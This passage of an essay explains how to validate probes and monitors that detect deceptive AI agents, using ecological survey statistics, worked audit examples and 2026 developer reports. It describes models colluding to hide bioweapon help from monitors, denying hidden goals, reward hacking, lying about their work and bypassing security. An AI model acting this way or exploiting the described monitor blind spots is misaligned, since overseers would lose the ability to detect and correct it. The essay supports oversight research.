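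Real misuse would also require people to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make success harder. But the trial's participants had only four hours of training and used general-purpose models, and more skilled users with specialised tools might have gained more. The models date from mid-2025, so the trial is poor evidence about the much stronger ones available in late 2026.

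More basically, the trial can't show whether higher benchmark scores go with larger real-world benefits. Everyone in the AI group had access to the same top-scoring models, so the trial provides only one point on a graph of score against benefit. Although the 153 participants are separate cases for testing whether these models helped novices, they are like Hurlbert's bags of leaves when the question is whether benchmark scores predict that help.

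A better test would randomly assign participants to models with low, medium or high benchmark scores, or to no AI. It should use outcomes that many people achieve, such as cell culture or the number of steps completed. Even then, it would need about 200 people per group, or roughly 800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in cell culture. The existing trial already took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

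## Using an imperfect indicator to estimate and decide

Because indicators can fail in many ways, some ecologists prefer to measure the condition of interest directly wherever possible. An accurate owl count is enough to learn about owls, but using it to learn about a forest also requires establishing where, for how long and for which other species the owls track the forest's condition, and what mechanism connects them. Very few studies of indicator species have done this work rigorously, and these ecologists expect that doing it would sometimes lead people to abandon the indicator.

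Direct measurement also relies on assumptions. The ecologist has to choose the right things to measure, understand the main processes and measure accurately, and will still leave most of the ecosystem unmeasured. Defenders of indicators, which ecologists also call surrogates, argue that a surrogate is justified when the target is too expensive or difficult to measure and someone has quantified the surrogate's error. Quantifying that error requires measuring the target at least some of the time, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

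When a program can compare an AI agent's report with a log of its actions, direct measurement is better than using an indicator. For example, a team doesn't need a probe to guess whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run. If measuring each case takes a set of experiments, as it may for lies about a model's own goals, a team can't measure every transcript, but it can measure a sample directly and use the indicator for the rest.

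### Double sampling

Surveys of nesting birds combine cheap and expensive measurements in this way. *Double Sampling to Estimate Density and Population Trends in Birds* (Bart and Earnst, 2002) describes a rapid survey of many plots and an intensive survey of some of the same plots to find the actual density. Suppose the rapid survey counts 600 birds on 100 plots, including 60 on ten plots where the intensive survey finds 80. The rapid survey therefore detects about 75% of the birds, so the estimate for all 100 plots is 600 / 0.75 = 800 birds. Foresters similarly combine aerial photographs with ground plots.

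Double sampling gives an unbiased estimate provided that the surveyors choose the plots at random and the intensive survey is itself unbiased, according to Bart, Droege and colleagues (2004) in *Density estimation in wildlife surveys*. Bart and Earnst also suggest using double sampling to test whether a rapid method is as accurate as its users assume.

An AI team could run a deception probe on every transcript and apply its reference standard to a random sample of the flagged transcripts and another of the unflagged ones. The figures in this example are imaginary:

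| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 300 | 9,700 |
| Audited at random | 200 | 300 |
| Deceptive among those audited | 80 (40%) | 3 (1%) |
| Estimated deceptive in total | 120 | 97 |

The estimate is 217 deceptive transcripts out of 10,000, or 2.2%. The probe missed 97 of them, nearly half. A team that counted every flagged transcript as deceptive would report a rate of 3%, and one that audited only the flagged transcripts would report 1.2%. If each audit takes half an hour, these 500 audits take 250 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to audit everything.

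### Three finds that dominate the uncertainty

The squared standard error of the estimated total is the sum of a term for each group:

SE² = Σ N² × p(1 − p) / n

Here N is the number of transcripts in the group, n is the number audited, and p is the share of audited transcripts that proved deceptive. The flagged group contributes 300² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 200 = 108 to the variance, and the unflagged group contributes 9,700² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 300 = 3,105. The standard error is the square root of 3,213, or about 57 transcripts, which gives the 2.2% estimate a 95% margin of error of 1.1 percentage points.

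About 97% of the variance comes from the unflagged group, where the auditors found only three deceptive transcripts. Each of those three counts as 32 transcripts in the total, while each one found in the flagged group counts as 1.5. Finding one more deceptive transcript in the unflagged group would have raised the estimate to 2.5%, and finding one fewer would have lowered it to 1.8%.

With so few deceptive transcripts found, the usual margin of error is only a rough guide. An exact 95% interval for 3 out of 300 is 0.2% to 2.9%, so the probe could have missed from 20 to 281 deceptive transcripts. If we treat the flagged group's total of 120 as known, the overall rate is between 1.4% and 4.0%, and the probe's sensitivity is between 30% and 86%.

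The team could reduce the margin slightly, from 1.1 to about 1.0 percentage points, by moving some audits to the unflagged group. The standard error is lowest when each group's share of the audits is proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), which here means auditing 66 flagged and 434 unflagged transcripts. Pooling several months of audits helps more, provided that neither the model nor its use has changed. For example, 18 finds in 1,800 unflagged transcripts would narrow the interval for that group to 0.6–1.6%.

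Auditors' mistakes can also have a large effect. If auditors wrongly call 1% of honest transcripts deceptive, they would mislabel about three of 300 unflagged transcripts on average, even if the probe had missed nothing. Each unflagged transcript they call deceptive therefore deserves a second, more thorough examination, preferably along with some of the unflagged transcripts they cleared. The auditors also shouldn't know which transcripts the probe flagged, because a flag could influence their verdict.

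Double sampling also helps track trends. Wildlife biologists who compare raw counts between years have to assume that surveyors detect the same share of animals each year, which is often false. Suppose the probe flags 450 transcripts the next month instead of 300, and an audit finds that 60 of 200 flagged transcripts and 2 of 300 unflagged ones are deceptive. The estimated total is then 135 + 64 = 199, or 2.0%, which gives no sign that deception has increased even though flags have risen by half.

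### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have extended this idea to predictions from any machine-learning system. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average prediction over a large unlabelled set of cases and subtract the average error on a small labelled set:

estimate = average of f (unlabelled cases) − average of (f − Y) (labelled cases)

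For the probe, f is 1 if it flags a transcript and Y is 1 if the transcript is deceptive. Survey statisticians have long used this formula to estimate averages and call it the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities. The confidence intervals are valid no matter how inaccurate the predictions are, but less accurate predictions make them wider.

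In the basic version of prediction-powered inference, the labelled and unlabelled cases must be random samples from the same population, and the predictor must not have been trained on either. A team therefore can't retrain its probe on the audited transcripts and then use them to correct it. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that prediction-powered inference, unlike an earlier way of correcting predictions, gave valid intervals without very strong assumptions.

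A valid interval that uses the probe may still be wider than one that ignores it. Suppose the rates are the same as before, the auditors choose 500 transcripts at random, regardless of flags, and the team also has 10,000 unaudited transcripts.

| How the team uses 500 audits | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Random audits, ignoring the probe | 1.3 points |
| Random audits with prediction-powered inference | 1.5 points |
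| Random audits with partial reliance on the probe | 1.1 points |
| 200 flagged and 300 unflagged | 1.1 points |
| 66 flagged and 434 unflagged | 1.0 points |

*Calculated for a true rate of 2.17%, using the normal approximation.*

The basic method does worse than ignoring the probe because the probe makes too many mistakes relative to the amount of deception. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for yes-or-no labels. With N unlabelled and n labelled cases, it is

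variance = p(1 − p)/N + [e − (θ − p)²]/n

where p is the share of cases flagged, θ is the true rate and e is the share that the detector gets wrong. Here e is 2.8%, made up of 1.8% false alarms and 1.0% misses. Without the probe, the variance would be θ(1 − θ)/n, and θ(1 − θ) is only 2.1%. The disadvantage grows as deception becomes rarer. With one deceptive transcript in 10,000 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the basic method would give a margin about ten times as wide as random audits alone.

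Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by choosing automatically how far to rely on the predictions. For an average, the estimate becomes

average of Y (labelled) + λ × [average of f (unlabelled) − average of f (labelled)]

Setting λ to 0 removes the probe from the formula, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value in this example is about 0.37, which reduces the margin to 1.1 points. The probe still saves limited work because it misses nearly half of the deceptive transcripts. If it caught 90% of them with the same number of flags, auditing 200 flagged and 300 unflagged transcripts would give a margin of about 0.6 points.

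AI researchers already use such corrections for language models that judge other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the judge's bias and reports the remaining uncertainty. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search-style rankings, where people label individual documents but the score is for the whole query, and tests it on a public benchmark and a live product experiment. Each additional example labelled by the judge reduces the variance without adding bias, as the second paper notes, but the reductions soon become small. Going from 10,000 unaudited transcripts to a million would barely change any of the margins in the table, since almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 audits.

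In the ranking study, human annotators supply the trusted labels, which would be much scarcer for deception.

### When several indicators are better than one

Ecologists often combine indicators into a multimetric index. The best-known is the Index of Biotic Integrity, which James Karr proposed in 1981 for judging streams by their fish. It uses 12 measures, such as the number of species, the share of top predators and the share of fish with disease or deformities. Each measure scores 1, 3 or 5 depending on how close it is to the value expected in a similar undisturbed stream, so the total runs from 12 to 60.

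The measures respond to different kinds of damage. A stream with a normal number of species might still have many diseased fish, so the index can pick up a problem that a species count would miss. Averaging also cancels some of the random error, but less of it when the measures' errors are correlated. The formula for the effective number of independent transcripts applies here too. If their errors are equally large, the twelve measures are worth 5.7 independent ones when the correlation between errors is 0.1, but only 1.8 when it is 0.5. A single total hides which measure was low, so a team using an index should keep the separate scores.

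The same problem affects agreement between yes-or-no detectors. Suppose that two detectors each catch 80% of deceptive transcripts and flag 5% of honest ones, and that one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. The chance that a transcript flagged by both is deceptive depends on how far their errors overlap:

| Errors | Deceptive transcripts both flag | Honest transcripts both flag | Chance that a double flag is correct |
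|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 0.25% | 20% |
| Partly shared | 70% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Identical | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |

If the errors are identical, the second flag adds nothing to the 1.6% that one flag gives. Even in the middle row, where half of one detector's false alarms are also false alarms for the other, the second flag adds very little. A team can check for shared errors by running both detectors on 10,000 transcripts that it has good reason to believe are honest. If the detectors' errors are independent, about 25 transcripts will be flagged by both. If both detectors flag the same 250, their agreement is weak evidence of deception.

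Copies of one model are especially likely to share errors, or even to protect one another. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built a model to demonstrate this and describes it in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). As a monitor, the model judges nearly all transcripts accurately. But it always classifies a transcript as safe when a copy of itself is helping with bioweapons, even though no label identifies the author. Asking five more copies would add no evidence, because they would all give the same answer.

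A probe and a language-model judge make a more promising pair because they use different inputs. FAR.AI trained another model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal. A judge that reads only the denial may have no evidence of the goal, whereas a probe might respond to something in the model's activations. FAR.AI argues that a linear probe can't collude with the model it monitors, because the probe has no goals, but concedes that a judge's broad knowledge may help it generalise better. Using both seems sensible, though the team should measure how often they make the same mistakes.

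### How much evidence each use requires

Choosing which transcripts to read first requires the least evidence. In the worked example, reading all 300 flagged transcripts would uncover about 120 deceptive ones, while reading 300 at random would uncover six or seven. The probe is worth using for this even if nobody knows how many cases it misses. The main risk is that reviewers stop reading unflagged transcripts.

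Estimating a rate requires a reference standard with known error rates and random audits of both the cases the probe flags and those it doesn't. The probe doesn't need to be especially accurate, because the audits correct for its mistakes. But the estimate applies only to the population the team sampled, so an audit of coding tasks doesn't give the rate of deception in negotiations.

Whether a flag should trigger an intervention depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If C is the cost of acting on an honest case and L is the cost of failing to act on a deceptive one, acting is worthwhile when

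P(deceptive | evidence) > C / (C + L)

Reading a transcript takes little effort, so a 1% probability of deception might be enough to justify it. Suspending an agent in the middle of important work might do as much harm as letting a deceptive one continue, in which case the threshold for suspension would be 50%. In the worked example, a flag from the probe puts the probability at 40%, which would justify reading the transcript but not suspending the agent. Suppose a second reviewer flags deceptive transcripts ten times as often as honest ones, and its errors are independent of the probe's. If it also flags the transcript, the probability rises to 87%, which would justify suspending the agent.

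A claim that a model is safe needs much stronger evidence, because it rests on the cases in which the detector found nothing. Suppose the probe flags none of the next 10,000 transcripts. By the rule of three, the expected number of correct flags could still be as high as about three. If the probe's sensitivity is only 30%, about ten of the transcripts could be deceptive, or one in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the probe is as sensitive to future lies as to those in the audit. A model with a hidden aim might deceive only when the stakes are high, which might never happen in ordinary transcripts. The number of deceptive transcripts is also a poor measure of danger, since one lie about a security breach could matter more than a thousand about skipped tests.

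### What developers reported in 2026

Developers' published accounts describe probes mainly as a way to find cases for closer examination. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal use of models. Activation probes are the first layer, called layer 0. In the next layers, a model reviews activity, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. People handle the response. The stated purpose is to let responders intervene before an incident escalates.

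This is a reasonable use for an imperfect signal that takes little compute. But if the later layers examine only what the earlier ones pass on, each layer's misses add to the total. If a probe catches 55% of cases and each of two later layers catches 90% of what it receives, the whole system catches about 45%. OpenAI evaluates its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors) and audits of current internal traffic. The audits are the natural place for double sampling, but they can measure what the probes miss only if they include a random sample of activity that no layer flagged.

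Anthropic has monitored activations during training. The system card for its Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on large-scale monitoring of transcripts from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, an automated system flagged transcripts in which features, patterns of activations that researchers associate with concepts, reached the 99th percentile. The flagged episodes included strategic manipulation and bypassing security. In one case, a feature that researchers had labelled as guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

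A percentile is a sensible cutoff for deciding what to read, but the number of flags is weak evidence of how common misbehaviour is. If the team calculates the percentile from the same transcripts it is screening, each feature will flag about 1% of them, whether the model misbehaves constantly or never. The team would also have to audit unflagged transcripts to estimate how often the model misbehaves.

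Probes can also target behaviour that is easier to verify than deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, built probes for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of this behaviour that allows efficient detection in real time. A team can often confirm such cheating by inspecting the model's work, so reliable labels should be easier to obtain than for hidden beliefs. The results apply to cheating, not to deception in general.

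Developers also make broader claims about whether a model is safe. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage to be "very low but not negligible". It cited internal monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals, and judged that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate this evidence. That last judgement matters a lot, because a model that could deceive well enough might distort several kinds of evidence at once. Combining different kinds of evidence is better than relying on one signal, but the conclusion is an expert judgement and not an error rate from a validated test.

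OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI describes safety cases for AI as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching those industries' rigour will be hard. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits as three sources of evidence. It also discusses whether test results carry over to real use and whether models recognise the tests.

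Outside assessors have begun to examine these measurements. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week project announced in November 2026. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. An outside team with internal access is well placed to answer this validation question.

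More published error rates would help too. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* calls for better ways to validate probes and notes that developers may have unpublished evidence of how well their monitoring works at scale. Without that evidence, outside researchers are building their tests "somewhat blind to what labs already know".

### A validation record

A safety team could collect its test results in a short record that accompanies the indicator. The proposed format below uses an imaginary probe that monitors a coding agent as its example. The audit figures come from the worked example, and all the figures are illustrative.

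| Entry | Deception probe for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of transcripts in which the agent knowingly gives its user a false account of its own work |
| Indicator | Linear probe, version 3, on one named version of the model. The score is the average over the agent's final report, with a fixed cutoff |
| Reference standard | Two auditors compare the report with the action log without seeing the score, then check whether the contrary evidence was in the agent's context. For disputed cases, they rerun the task with a user who already knows the truth |
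| Errors in the reference standard | Auditors disagreed on 4% of transcripts. In 200 cases with a known answer, they called 1 of 150 honest reports deceptive and missed 6 of 50 deceptive ones |
| Error rates in use | 40% of flags correct (95% interval 33% to 47%). 1% of unflagged transcripts deceptive (0.2% to 2.9%). Sensitivity about 55% (30% to 86%), specificity about 98% |
| Groups held out | Three of twelve model organisms and five of twenty task templates. The probe caught 82% of lies in familiar groups and 61% in the held-out groups |
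| Settings covered | Internal coding tasks in English, with software tools, lasting up to four hours |
| Settings not covered | Conversations with customers, negotiations, deliberate underperformance on tests, misleading statements that are literally true, lies about the model's goals |
| Expiry conditions | Six months pass, the model receives further training, the agent gets new tools, more than 8% of tasks are unlike the calibration tasks, or anyone uses the score to train or select a model |
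| Permitted decisions | Rank transcripts for review. Estimate the monthly rate from 500 random audits. Open an investigation once a person has confirmed a flag |
| Decisions not permitted | Suspend an agent on a flag alone. Compare different models by their number of flags. Cite a lack of flags as evidence that a model is safe |

The target needs the most careful wording because every other entry depends on it. If the team had written "deception", a reader might assume that the probe also detects hidden goals. This definition limits the claim to something the auditors can largely check against a log.

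Errors in the reference standard limit what the team can conclude from the other figures. It raised one false alarm in 150 honest reports, a rate of 0.7%. At that rate, false alarms alone would produce about two of the three finds among the unflagged transcripts. The team should therefore treat the estimate of 97 missed cases as provisional until it has re-examined those three transcripts. If only one of them is confirmed and no other verdict changes, the estimate of missed cases falls to 32 and the probe's estimated sensitivity rises to 79%.

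The team should list the permitted decisions before it sees the final results, so that it can't lower the standard unnoticed if the error rate is disappointing. It should also leave blank any entry for which it has no evidence, and restrict the probe's use accordingly. For example, a team that has audited only flagged transcripts would have to leave the probe's sensitivity blank. It could still use the probe to choose what to read first, but not to estimate how often the agent deceives its users.
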